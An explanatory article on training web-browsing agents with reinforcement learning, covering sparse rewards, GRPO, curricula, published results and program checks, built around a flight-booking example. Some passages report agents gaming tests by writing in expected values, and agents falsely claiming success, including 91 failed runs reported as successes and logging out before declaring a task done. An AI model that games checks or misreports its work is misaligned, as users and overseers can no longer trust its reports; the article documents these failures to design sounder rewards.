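# Reinforcement learning for web tasks: rewards, actions and what the agent can see

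## What does reinforcement learning need from a task, and what does a web task offer?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more likely. The method produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human, and AI companies now use it to make language models better at mathematics and programming. They also use it to train web agents, models that operate a web browser to carry out a user's instructions, such as booking a flight. Researchers disagree about how well the method suits this work.

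*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a, which leads to a new state and a reward r. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; in a current web agent, the policy is a language model. A trajectory is the record of one whole attempt. Training aims to raise the expected value of the return, R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

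In most web tasks the reward is sparse. Every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability that the agent completes the task.

A policy can learn from such a signal only if it sometimes succeeds. If a hundred attempts all earn 0, the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. For this reason, Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* recommends concentrating on tasks that the agent completes roughly 30 to 70 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward that tracks what the user wanted, attempts that can be repeated thousands of times, observations that contain the information needed for the next decision, and an environment that stays the same long enough for what the agent learns to remain valid.

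### A flight booking, step by step

An agent might be told to "Book the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 March, under $250" on a practice site, meaning a website copied for training. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) reports that lawyers at United Airlines came across one such copy, a near-perfect replica of the company's site, in the summer of 2025. After they sent a takedown notice, the replica's builder, Div Garg, renamed it "Fly Unified".

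The attempt opens on the search form, which developers can present to the agent in several ways. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. The page's HTML code holds more detail, but Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebAgent-R1* that it can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. An accessibility tree is a stripped-down list of the page's elements with their roles and labels, such as a text box labelled "From" or a button labelled "Search". *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a screenshot together with the page's address, the open tabs and a short message about what the last action changed.

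The agent clicks the "From" box and types "Boston". A menu of airports drops down, giving the agent a new observation, and it clicks the right entry. Typing "Chicago" brings up two airports, O'Hare and Midway, and the instruction allows either. The agent then selects a one-way trip, opens the calendar, clicks 12 March and presses "Search". It has taken about ten actions and received a reward of 0 for each.

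The results page lists the day's flights. The agent filters for nonstop service, sorts by price and compares the lowest fare, say $212, with the $250 limit. On later pages, it enters the passenger's name and declines seats and bags, either of which could push the total over the limit. It then pays with a test card and reaches a confirmation page with a booking code.

A program check, which is code that inspects the site's database, then looks for one new booking with the right airports, date and price. If the booking is there, the attempt earns a reward of 1. An agent that picked 13 March earns 0, the same as one that never got past the first box. The reward alone does not show which of twenty or more actions was wrong, so training methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compare many attempts at the same task.

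### The case that web tasks suit the method

Web tasks suit reinforcement learning mainly because a program can check the result at the end. *WebShop* (2022), which introduced a simulated online shop for training agents, argued that interactive learning needs feedback a computer can work out without paying people to judge each attempt. *WebArena* (2023), a set of realistic websites that researchers run on their own machines, bases its reward on what happened on the site. If the instruction is to place an order, the reward function checks that an order exists.

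In Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, said that earlier training relied on people comparing pairs of answers, and that people are poor judges who, for instance, favour length. Progress in mathematics and programming came from cleaner signals, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Douglas conceded that these signals are imperfect too, since models sometimes find out what a test looks for and write in the expected values. For a web task, a booking in a database looks like the same sort of signal.

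The second attraction is the browser's small set of inputs. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained has 13 tools: it can click, hover, drag, type, press keys, scroll, open an address, go back, wait, open, switch or close a tab, and declare the task finished. The same tools work on an airline's, a shop's or a bank's website, whereas a program that called each company's software directly would need a new set of commands for each one.

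Copies of real websites let an agent practice the same task many times. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a copy of Airbnb on which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and a grader checks the answer. Developers can reset such a copy after every attempt and run many browsers at once. Training a beginner on real sites would be too risky, because Amazon warns that an untrained agent will click at random, delete data or buy $5,000 items. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* adds that agents need a lot of practice with dull, elementary interactions, which a copy can provide without limit.

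### The case against

Amazon's recipe also lists what makes the training hard: attempts run to hundreds of steps, the set of possible actions is huge, and rewards are sparse. Longer attempts fail more often because mistakes compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a twenty-step booking 82 percent of the time and a two-hundred-step task 13 percent of the time.

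The check can also be wrong. If it passes a booking that never went through, or fails a valid one, training will push the agent towards whatever the faulty check rewards. Many requests are also too vague to give the check anything definite to test. Amazon contrasts "Buy a shirt" with a request for the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M. The flight instruction is specific like the second request, since it fixes the route, date, number of stops and maximum price, but people often ask for something vaguer, such as "a reasonable flight on Thursday".

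The 13 tools allow far more than 13 actions, because the agent can click any of perhaps two hundred elements and type any text. Bricken, Douglas's colleague at Anthropic, said in the same interview that real tasks have so many possible actions that the model must already lean towards sensible ones.

Part of the state is also hidden from the agent. The page shows a fare of $212 but not the number of seats left at that price, which is stored in the airline's database. Another customer may take the last one while the agent is typing the passenger's name. Wei and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent logs out of an account and then has to edit its profile, a page it can no longer reach. Both they and Yang and colleagues therefore model web tasks as decision-making under partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state that determines what happens next.

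Finally, websites change. In *WebArena*, the same action in the same state always has the same result. On the open web, Amazon notes, an overnight redesign can turn a correct trajectory into a misleading example. Yang and colleagues, who trained on live sites, name three obstacles: pages that keep changing, browser sessions that are slow and break easily, and open-ended tasks that lack a reliable rule-based check.

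Much of the disagreement depends on whether people have in mind a replica of a website or the real one. On a replica of United's site, the developer owns the database, can undo every purchase and decides when the pages change. On the real site, outsiders can't access the database, and each successful attempt buys a ticket. Alexander Yue of Browser Use writes in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that synthetic copies are reproducible and easy to verify but leave out part of the real web. His company sells browser agents, so it has an interest in the question. Sparse rewards and the wide choice of actions cause problems in both settings, and they stopped the first experiments.

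### Early experiments, 2017 to 2023

The history begins with *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a platform on which agents completed web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, consists of small exercises in a window of 160 by 210 pixels, such as ticking specified boxes or forwarding an email. The agents first learned to imitate about 200 human demonstrations per task, then trained with reinforcement learning.

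Liu and colleagues used a more realistic task, the flight search form from the Alaska Airlines mobile site, which had over 200 page elements and needed at least 11 actions. They estimated that a randomly acting agent had a chance below 10⁻²⁰ of earning any positive reward. That is plausible, since eleven successive choices among roughly 200 elements give about 2 × 10²⁵ sequences, very few of which fill in the form. At that probability, a million browsers each making one attempt per second would need over three million years, on average, to succeed once.

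Their remedy was to take the outline of a demonstration ("click a text box, then type a value from the instruction") and let the agent try only actions that fit it. With one demonstration, the agent reached an average reward of 0.97 on the basic form. A perfect form earns 1, and a partly correct one earns partial credit. The best earlier result was 0.57, from about 80 demonstrations.

*Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) used flight booking as its hardest test, with no human demonstrations. The form had three fields (origin, destination and date), and with more than 700 airports there were over 14 million possible instructions. A correct form earned +1, a wrong one earned −1, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Without extra help, the agent never succeeded. In one variant it learned to press "submit" at the first step, because if every attempt ends in −1,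 the shortest attempt has the smallest total penalty. Removing the step penalty or the penalty for failure did not help. The agent either still submitted at once or acted at random until time ran out.

The agent began to make progress when Gur and colleagues made two changes together. They showed it which words in the instruction matched words on the page, and they made the early exercises easier. At first a scripted helper filled in most of the form, leaving the agent perhaps one field to complete, and the helper did less as training went on. Success rose above 90 percent. When they used partial reward instead of easier exercises, giving a third of the total for each correct field, the agent solved the task completely.

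The experiment supports both views. The agent mastered a flight form with millions of variants through reinforcement learning, but only after its designers supplied either a helper that had access to the right answer or a reward based on comparing the page with the finished form. The task also ended at the form, so the agent never compared fares or paid.

Later work moved from single forms to whole sites. In *WebShop*, agents had to find and buy a product matching a written description, using a short list of shop-specific actions such as search and purchase. *WebArena* offered working sites, including a shop and a discussion forum. *WEBSERV* (2025), a later training environment, describes WebArena's accessibility tree as a compromise between raw page code and views designed for one task, because it drops much of the clutter but still works across different sites.

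By then, agents started from a language model instead of random actions. Andrej Karpathy, one of the builders of *World of Bits*, said in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the web-agent project had come "way too early", because an agent pressing keys at random earned too little reward to learn anything and the language model had to come first. Douglas said that learning curves in 2017 stayed flat for a long time before they rose, whereas a language model already knows how to do some of the tasks and so earns reward from the start.

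Wei and colleagues found that an untrained model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 8.5 percent of its attempts at a set of *WebArena* tasks, or about one in twelve. Imitating recorded attempts raised the success rate to 20.6 percent, and reinforcement learning with a plain 0-or-1 reward then raised it to 44.8 percent. These tasks differ from the Alaska Airlines form, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a model can learn from one success in twelve attempts and not from one in 10²⁰.

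### The forecasts of 2025

In 2025 people disagreed publicly about how far this would go and how soon. Douglas told Patel in the spring interview that computer use, meaning operating a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, was not fundamentally different from software engineering and was only "slightly harder" to fit into feedback loops than mathematics and coding. He said it had progressed more slowly because the laboratories had too few people for everything and prioritized coding, which was more valuable and more tractable. Douglas answered "Yeah, totally" when Patel asked whether flight booking would be "totally solved" by May 2026.

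Bricken was a little more guarded. He thought models could already more or less plan a weekend away but were unreliable, and that cookie banners and the like made the internet "kind of a hostile place". Both men hedged on tax returns. Douglas did not expect an agent to handle them by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust". He was confident that one could handle expense receipts by the end of 2026, but thought a full return depended on whether someone at a laboratory cared enough to train for it.

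In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) bet against a forecast he attributed to his guests, that by the end of 2026 an agent told "Go do my taxes" would complete the job through to submission. The forecast in the transcript is less firm. His main objection was the length of each attempt. If an agent must work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, each reward requires two hours of computation, and processing images adds more. He also argued that models have no large body of recorded computer use to learn from, as they have internet text for language, and that even simple-looking training ideas had taken years to work. He gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, but allowed that a language model's general knowledge might make up for some of the missing data.

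The essay does not dispute the forecast about flights, and its main objection is much weaker there because a booking takes minutes, so the reward comes soon after any mistakes. Recorded data is scarce for both flight booking and taxes. Neither side settled whether an agent must practise each kind of errand separately. Bricken thought an agent might manage taxes without specific training, while Douglas kept returning to whether somebody would do the work. If Douglas was right about that, flight booking was a good candidate, because somebody had already built a simulated airline by that summer.

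## How does a model learn to use websites from success and failure?

Developers usually train a web agent in three stages. They start with a pretrained language model, which has learned from text what a departure date is and what a "Search" button does, but often makes mistakes when using a browser. They then train the model to imitate recorded successful attempts, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts.

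Imitation trains the model on one decision at a time. Each training example pairs a situation h (the instruction, the earlier actions and the current page) with the action a that the demonstrator took next. Training raises log π(a | h), the logarithm of the model's probability for that action. The demonstrator is now often a larger model instead of a person. Yang and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model attempt each task four times, used another model to identify the successful attempts, and kept the shortest one for each task.

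A model trained only by imitation has seen only the pages that its demonstrators reached. If it clicks 13 March by mistake, it may land on a page that isn't in any recording and have no example of how to get back. Wei and colleagues add that imitation gives a model no chance to try strategies that aren't in the recordings. Reinforcement learning lets the model try such strategies and learn to recover from its mistakes, because it visits the pages that its own actions lead to.

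### From rewards to changes in the model

Most of the recent trials use some version of GRPO. The agent attempts the same task G times, and attempt i ends with a reward Rᵢ. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries the Boston to Chicago booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would get +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. An attempt with the rarer outcome always has the larger effect.

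Training then makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of attempts with negative advantages less likely. To keep the changes small, it tracks a ratio for every token that the agent wrote, including its reasoning:

ρ = π_new(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

The denominator is the probability that the model gave the token when it made the attempt, and the numerator is the probability it gives now. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, training maximizes

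J = (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ (average over the tokens of step t of min[ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ])

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits, here 0.8 and 1.28. In a successful attempt, raising a token's probability improves J until the token is 1.28 times as likely as before, and then there is nothing more to gain. In a failed attempt, the incentive to lower a token's probability stops at 0.8 times the old value. The limits matter because developers reuse each batch of attempts, which are slow to collect. Yang and colleagues got the best results from two passes over each batch. One pass learned slowly. With three, rewards in training stayed high while the success rate on test tasks peaked early and then fell.

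The formula treats every step in an attempt alike, so if an attempt failed because the agent clicked 13 March, typing "Boston" into the right box also gets −0.58. Comparing attempts across the group corrects much of this error. Suppose that four of the eight attempts clicked 12 March, two of which went wrong later, and the other four clicked 13 March. The pushes on clicking 12 March add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and those on clicking 13 March add up to about −2.3. All eight attempts typed "Boston", so the pushes on that action cancel out. The agent therefore learns to pick the right date even though no one marked the date as the mistake.

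This correction works only on average. If both successful attempts happened to open the baggage page for no reason, that detour also gets +1.73, and it takes more groups to cancel out the error. The comparison also gets weaker as an attempt goes on, because the eight attempts end up on different pages and share fewer decisions.

Researchers differ on how to weight long attempts. Wei and colleagues divide each attempt's contribution by its number of steps. Yang and colleagues don't, because doing so would weaken the signal from harder tasks, which take more steps. Amazon recommends normalizing by length because long failures could otherwise outweigh everything else. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by a reported comparison.

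### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate on the task | Mixed outcomes in a group of 5 | Mixed outcomes in a group of 8 |
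|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
| 30% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 34% |

At a 1 percent success rate, about eleven groups in twelve are wasted. Larger groups help but require more attempts. Yang and colleagues used groups of five, discarded the uniform ones and kept sampling until they had 48 mixed groups for each round of training. This gave them 240 usable attempts a round, or 33,600 over 140 rounds. They collected about 54,000 attempts in total, so they discarded more than a third.

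This arithmetic is the reason for the warm start, a short period of imitation before reinforcement learning. When Wei and colleagues skipped it with a 3-billion-parameter model that succeeded 6.1 percent of the time, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse, because it kept producing incomplete commands and rarely earned a reward. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) found the same in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* on WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in business software. With reinforcement learning alone, the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 8.3 to 8.0 percent. But on MiniWoB++, an extended version of the MiniWoB exercises, the same model rose from 29.5 to 43.5 percent without imitation.

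The 8 percent average comes from a few tasks that the model sometimes completes and many that it never does. If every task had that success rate, about half of all groups of eight would be mixed, but a task the model never completes produces no mixed groups. Even after both imitation and reinforcement learning, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues give sorting and filtering lists as examples of the hard tasks, and the flight booking needs both.

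More imitation is not always better, however. Yang and colleagues compared their 412 demonstrations with a larger set of 1,900. The model trained on the larger set started relatively strong but soon stopped improving and finished lower. The larger set was also less carefully chosen, so its size may not fully explain the result. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added long written reasoning to the demonstrations. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score after imitation from 20.0 to 24.5 percent, but lowered its score after reinforcement learning from 33.9 to 30.3 percent. They suspect that the model had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and explored less. If so, the cause is again a lack of contrast, because the model's eight attempts would be nearly identical.

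### Choosing what to practise

Amazon's advice to concentrate on tasks with success rates of roughly 30 to 70 percent follows from the same formula. In that range, at least 94 percent of groups of eight attempts have mixed outcomes. Amazon's system tracks recent results for each task and changes how often the task comes up, because a task that is too hard now may fall within the range later. Discarding uniform groups has a similar effect, but the developer has to run the attempts first.

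Another approach is to invent tasks of the right difficulty. For *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had only about a thousand instructions with recorded solutions for the practice sites of *WebArena*. After each phase of training, they had a language model write variations on instructions that the agent had failed. A second network, trained to predict the agent's chance of success, scored each new instruction, and they kept those that scored between 0.05 and 0.75. They also used GPT-4o to remove tasks that the sites could not support. If an agent keeps failing the flight booking, the variations might include a one-way search with no price limit, which it could complete often enough to learn from.

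The evidence for focusing training on harder tasks is mixed. Vattikonda and colleagues tried a sampler that favoured tasks the model had partly mastered. It helped when reinforcement learning started from the untrained model but hurt after a warm start, perhaps because it concentrated too heavily on the harder tasks. Dropping attempts with zero advantage helped in most settings.

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a much larger collection of about 292,000 tasks on live sites. They rated difficulty by the number of facts a correct attempt had to establish. Training on a mixture weighted towards harder tasks peaked at 34.5 percent on their test, training on easy tasks alone at 36.9 percent, and sampling uniformly from the whole collection at 38.2 percent. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much on 1,167 test tasks. They believe the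 harder mixture did worse because the collection has relatively few hard tasks, so the agent kept repeating them and overfitted. Removing half of the subject areas lowered the peak further, to 31.0 percent.

Variety therefore seems to matter as well as difficulty. An agent that practises on one airline's booking form at the right success rate may still learn little about another airline's. Amazon's band is a sensible way to avoid wasted attempts, but its post doesn't compare the band with uniform sampling. A developer who applied it too strictly could also end up with too few websites to train on.

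### Giving credit to particular steps

Partial credit is a less drastic remedy when every attempt fails. Amazon recommends rewarding milestones that the check can detect, partly because punishing every step of a failed attempt can suppress useful skills, such as correct navigation before a later mistake. In the flight booking, the milestones might be reaching the results for the right date and selecting the right flight. If eight failed attempts reached different milestones, they would receive different rewards, and the model could learn from them.

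GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of a partial reward can stop mattering. If four attempts earn 0.1 for reaching the results page and four earn nothing, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had completed the booking and four had failed. When no attempt in the group succeeds, a small partial reward can therefore affect training as strongly as a full success would. This helps early in training, but it also means that a badly chosen milestone can strongly reinforce the wrong behavior.

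Other methods estimate the value of each step. Qi and colleagues trained a value network V, which predicts the chance of eventual success from the current state. The advantage of a step is the average of the change in V and the final reward minus V before the step. Suppose V is 0.50 before the agent picks a date and 0.05 after it clicks 13 March, and the booking fails, giving a final reward of 0. The click's advantage is ½(0.05 − 0.50) + ½(0 − 0.50), about −0.48. Typing "Boston", which raised V from 0.48 to 0.50, has an advantage of ½(0.02) + ½(0 − 0.48), or −0.23. Both steps are penalized, but the penalty for the wrong date is about twice as large. This method needs a second network to learn which pages lead to success, and if that network's estimates are wrong, training penalizes the wrong steps. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing attempts with each other.

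*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies largely on fixed rules to decide which steps to penalize. A step gets a penalty if its command fails to execute. Otherwise, it gets no penalty if the page address changes or the click lands on something interactive. If neither happens and the screen stays exactly the same, the penalty applies. In the remaining cases, a model judges whether the step made progress. The system adds these penalties to a judged score for the whole attempt. The rules detect wasted actions much better than wrong decisions. They catch clicks on empty space, but clicking the wrong date, such as 13 March, would pass because the date is interactive.

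Bai and colleagues also tried to reduce wasted steps. They excluded from training any step that left the screenshot unchanged, even in a successful attempt, and the agent then needed fewer attempts to improve. Cutting the maximum length of attempts from 15, 30 and 45 steps (for easy, medium and hard tasks) to 10, 20 and 30 helped more, raising the peak score from 38.2 to 42.9 percent. They think shorter attempts focus learning on the decisions that matter, because fewer pointless steps receive credit.

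The step limit can be too low. Yang and colleagues found that an agent trained with at most 10 steps scored more than six points lower on each of two tests with longer tasks than one trained with their final method, which allowed 15 steps at first and 30 later. With a 10-step limit, an agent could never earn a reward for a flight booking that takes 20 or more actions unless it could combine several actions in one step.

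### OpenWebRL in detail

Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL, which appeared in June 2026, is the fullest public test of this sequence on live sites. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots and trained it on the 412 demonstrations from 70 websites. For reinforcement learning, they used about 2,200 tasks from Bai and colleagues' collection, after removing near-duplicates, tasks on unstable websites and tasks that overlapped with their tests.

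The agent practised in up to 100 isolated browsers at once. An attempt scored 1 if the agent followed the required command format and a judge model classed the task as done, −1 if the attempt ended because of repeated malformed commands, and 0 in most other cases. The agent could issue several commands in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing and pressing Enter, which saved time on slow websites. The main training run lasted 90 rounds, with at most 15 steps per attempt, and took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, a modest amount by the standards of AI companies. Another 50 rounds followed, with at most 30 steps per attempt.

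| Test on live sites | At the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (595 tasks on popular websites) | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 longer tasks on 136 websites) | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepShop (150 shopping tasks) | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| Average | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |

Imitation added 12.7 points to the average, and reinforcement learning added another 16.4. On 150 or 300 tasks, chance can shift a score by several points, but it would not produce gains of 14 to 20 points on all three tests. The trained model also outscored the 235-billion-parameter model it had imitated, which averaged 62.3 percent under the same 30-step limit. More faithful imitation would probably not have achieved that. The agent also took fewer steps, averaging 8.9 per attempt, down from 14.0.

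On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning raised success by 22.3 points when it followed the imitation warm start, but by only 2.3 points when it started from the original model. Without the warm start, most of the improvement came on easy and medium tasks. This is consistent with the table of mixed groups, which suggests that the original model succeeded often enough on the easier tasks to learn from them, but too rarely on the hard ones.

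The comparisons with rival agents are much weaker evidence than the before-and-after figures. Yang and colleagues copied many of the rivals' scores from two other papers, and the tests ran at different times on websites that change, with different software around the models. Several of the agents with copied scores also had an advantage, because they could take up to 100 steps for each task instead of 30. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, averaged 51.4 percent with 30 steps and 61.9 percent with 100. OpenWebRL still beat OpenAI's computer-use preview, which averaged 51.3 percent with 100 steps, and came close to Google's, at 69.3 percent.

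### The other trials

| Trial | At the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, practice sites | 4.8% | – | 42.4% | – |
| Wei and colleagues, 3 billion, practice sites | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% | slightly below 6.1% |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion, practice sites | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% | – |
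| Vattikonda and colleagues, 8 billion, MiniWoB++ | 29.5% | 55.2% | 67.2% | 43.5% |
| Vattikonda and colleagues, 8 billion, WorkArena | 8.3% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| Bai and colleagues, 8 billion, live sites | 26.2% | – | – | 42.9% |

The tests differ between rows, so only the changes within a row mean much. In trials that measured both stages, reinforcement learning added 7 to 24 points to the score from imitation learning.

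Qi and colleagues' 2024 result was an early sign that the method worked with language models on whole websites. Besides the invented tasks and the value network, their system included a penalty for moving too far from the previous phase's policy and a store of old successes to prevent forgetting. It replayed only stored actions that the current model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.95, which left out those the model already knew well and those still too hard for it.

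Wei and colleagues reached about the same score some six months later with a much simpler method: 9,460 recorded attempts for imitation, 647 practice tasks, program checks and a form of GRPO. The difference between 42.4 and 44.8 percent could be due to chance on 165 test tasks. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7 to 56.7 percent on a site for software projects but fell from 33.3 to 23.1 percent on a map site, though each site had only a few dozen test tasks. *WEBSERV* points out that the attempts ran against a shared web server and could interfere with each other. GRPO assumes that the attempts in a group face the same task. If one attempt cancels an order that another needs to find, the second may fail even if its actions were correct, and training will still penalize those actions.

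Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence that the skill carries over to new websites. Each of their 1,167 test tasks came from a different website, and they excluded all of those websites from training. They added no imitation stage, but their starting model had already learned from web data and succeeded about a quarter of the time. The 42.9 percent is the agent's highest test score during training, so it probably overstates the agent's performance slightly.

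Their method was also simpler than GRPO. It raised the probability of every action in successful attempts, except those that changed nothing, and ignored failures. Results conflict on whether this is enough. When Yang and colleagues trained their own warm-started model on successes alone, its test score fell below 30 percent, while GRPO raised it above 50 percent. That version also lacked the rule for discarding uniform groups, so ignoring failures may not be the only cause. The number of tasks may matter too. Bai and colleagues' agent rarely attempted the same task twice, whereas Yang and colleagues' agent repeated the same 2,200 tasks many times, and a model that keeps copying its own successes on familiar tasks could easily stop trying other approaches.

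Vattikonda and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning is worth the computation it uses, since more imitation training might have helped as much. They trained 1,370 configurations, varying ten settings and the point at which training switched from imitation to reinforcement learning. They counted the computation used in both stages, including the demonstrator's failed attempts. To judge each setting, they repeatedly drew random samples from the finished runs and noted which values appeared in the best run of each sample.

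On MiniWoB++, training by imitation alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Training that switched to reinforcement learning partway through reached the same score after about 6, and then went higher. Switching early, though not immediately, worked best. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning helps on short tasks, since the best policies on MiniWoB++ need only two to five steps.

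Reinforcement learning helped less on tasks that the agent had never practised. The figures in the table are for new versions of practised tasks, such as the same form with different names and dates. On unpractised WorkArena tasks, imitation reached 26.4 percent and reinforcement learning 28.8 percent, each with a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain could be chance. On MiniWoB++, the corresponding rise was from 56.7 to 63.3 percent. For the flight booking, this suggests that practice on one route and date should help with others on the same site, but is less certain to help with a different kind of errand.

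### What commercial scores leave out

Trials like these can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because researchers give the same model the same test before and after it. Scores for commercial agents such as OpenAI's and Google's computer-use previews cannot isolate that effect, since they may reflect a better pretrained model, more demonstrations, more reinforcement learning or better software around the model. Yang and colleagues note that the companies keep their training data and methods closed.

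After reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues' model completed 38.1 percent of *WebArena* tasks, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Their full system, which adds separate components for planning, locating items on the page, reviewing mistakes and summarizing, scored 71.6 percent. Readers can't tell from the second figure alone how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

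One weakness of the public trials is that they train small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model succeeds more often at the start, so it should waste fewer groups of attempts, but it also has less room to improve on the same tests. Vattikonda and colleagues caution that the best balance between imitation and reinforcement learning may differ for larger models.

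## When can a program check that a web task was done?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and an agent's own report of success is easy to collect but unreliable. One developer tested two models on four small browser tasks, running each model 20 times per task, for 160 runs in total. The developer set a success condition for each task in advance, hid it from the agent and checked the page against it after each run. In 91 runs the agent failed but reported success. In another five it ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion, and it never admitted failure. The test is small, and nobody else has repeated it. The result also depends on the kind of failure. When the developer cut off a login session halfway through, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

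A larger comparison shows that the software around the model also affects how accurately an agent reports success. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on 152 tasks. In one program, GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task finished, but the websites' records confirmed only 59 percent. In another, it declared 64 percent finished and completed 63 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in one program, made the opposite error, ending 18 of its 87 successful attempts without declaring them finished. If training rewarded the declaration, an agent could raise its reward just by declaring success more often, so developers look for evidence outside the agent's control.

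### Kinds of program check

The simplest program check compares the agent's answer with a stored one, which suits tasks where the agent only has to look something up. *WebArena* has a strict rule that requires the two answers to be identical, for example when the task is to name the customer with the most cancelled orders. A looser rule requires the answer to contain certain words, such as a customer's name and email address. When the answer can take many forms, a language model compares its meaning with that of the stored answer.

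Another kind of check inspects a page. *WebArena* has a task that asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York. The check opens the latest post and looks for "/f/nyc" in the address and "a car in NYC" in the text. A post that said "Never rent a car in NYC" would also pass. For the flight booking, a page check might look for "Booking confirmed" and "12 March" on the last page. It would miss a second booking the agent had made earlier.

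A database check compares the site's records before and after the attempt. Emelyanov and colleagues use a related method in which their imitation websites log events as they happen. Buying a rail ticket requires seven events: choosing the departure station, arrival station, date, train and tariff, adding the ticket to the basket, and paying successfully. An agent that picks the wrong tariff but gets the other six right receives a reward of 0.

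An event log records steps that the final state may not show, but most conditions in *WebPageBench* are met if a matching event happened at any point. So an agent that bought the right ticket and then a wrong one could pass, unless the task's author had ruled that out. In 34 of 89 separate runs with an older model, the developer of the 160-run test saw the agent log in, click "Logout" and report success. A check for a login event would have passed those runs, but the check of the final page failed them.

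### A check for the flight booking

To check the task "Book the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 March, under $250", a program can copy the airline's database just before and after the attempt. It gives a reward of 1 only if every condition in this table holds.

| Condition | What the program compares | What an outsider can see on a live site |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one new, paid reservation | Reservations present after the attempt but not before | The confirmation page and the traveller's own account |
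| Right passenger, route and date | Fields of the new reservation, with O'Hare and Midway both allowed | The confirmation page |
| Nonstop | The number of stops on the booked flight | The flight details |
| Under $250 | The total charged, including seats and bags | The receipt |
| Lowest fare then on offer | The fare paid and all qualifying fares at that moment | Only the fares that the search page displayed |
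| Nothing else changed | All other records, apart from the payment and the seat count | Very little |

The fifth condition needs the most care. Let F(t) be the set of nonstop flights from Boston to Chicago on 12 March that have a seat for sale at time t, when the agent pays. The booked flight b must satisfy

price(b) = min { price(f) : f in F(t) }

Suppose an agent must book the cheapest flight, which costs $212. If the last seat at that price sells before the agent pays, the right answer becomes the next cheapest flight. If two flights cost $212, the program must accept either one. A program that compares the booking with a single stored reservation would wrongly reject one of them.

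*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for test designers, which recommends that the stored solution cover every state a successful attempt could produce. The paper also recommends checking parts of the state that the task should leave alone, as in the last row of the table. For example, an agent that books the right flight but cancels the traveller's trip in April has not completed the task.

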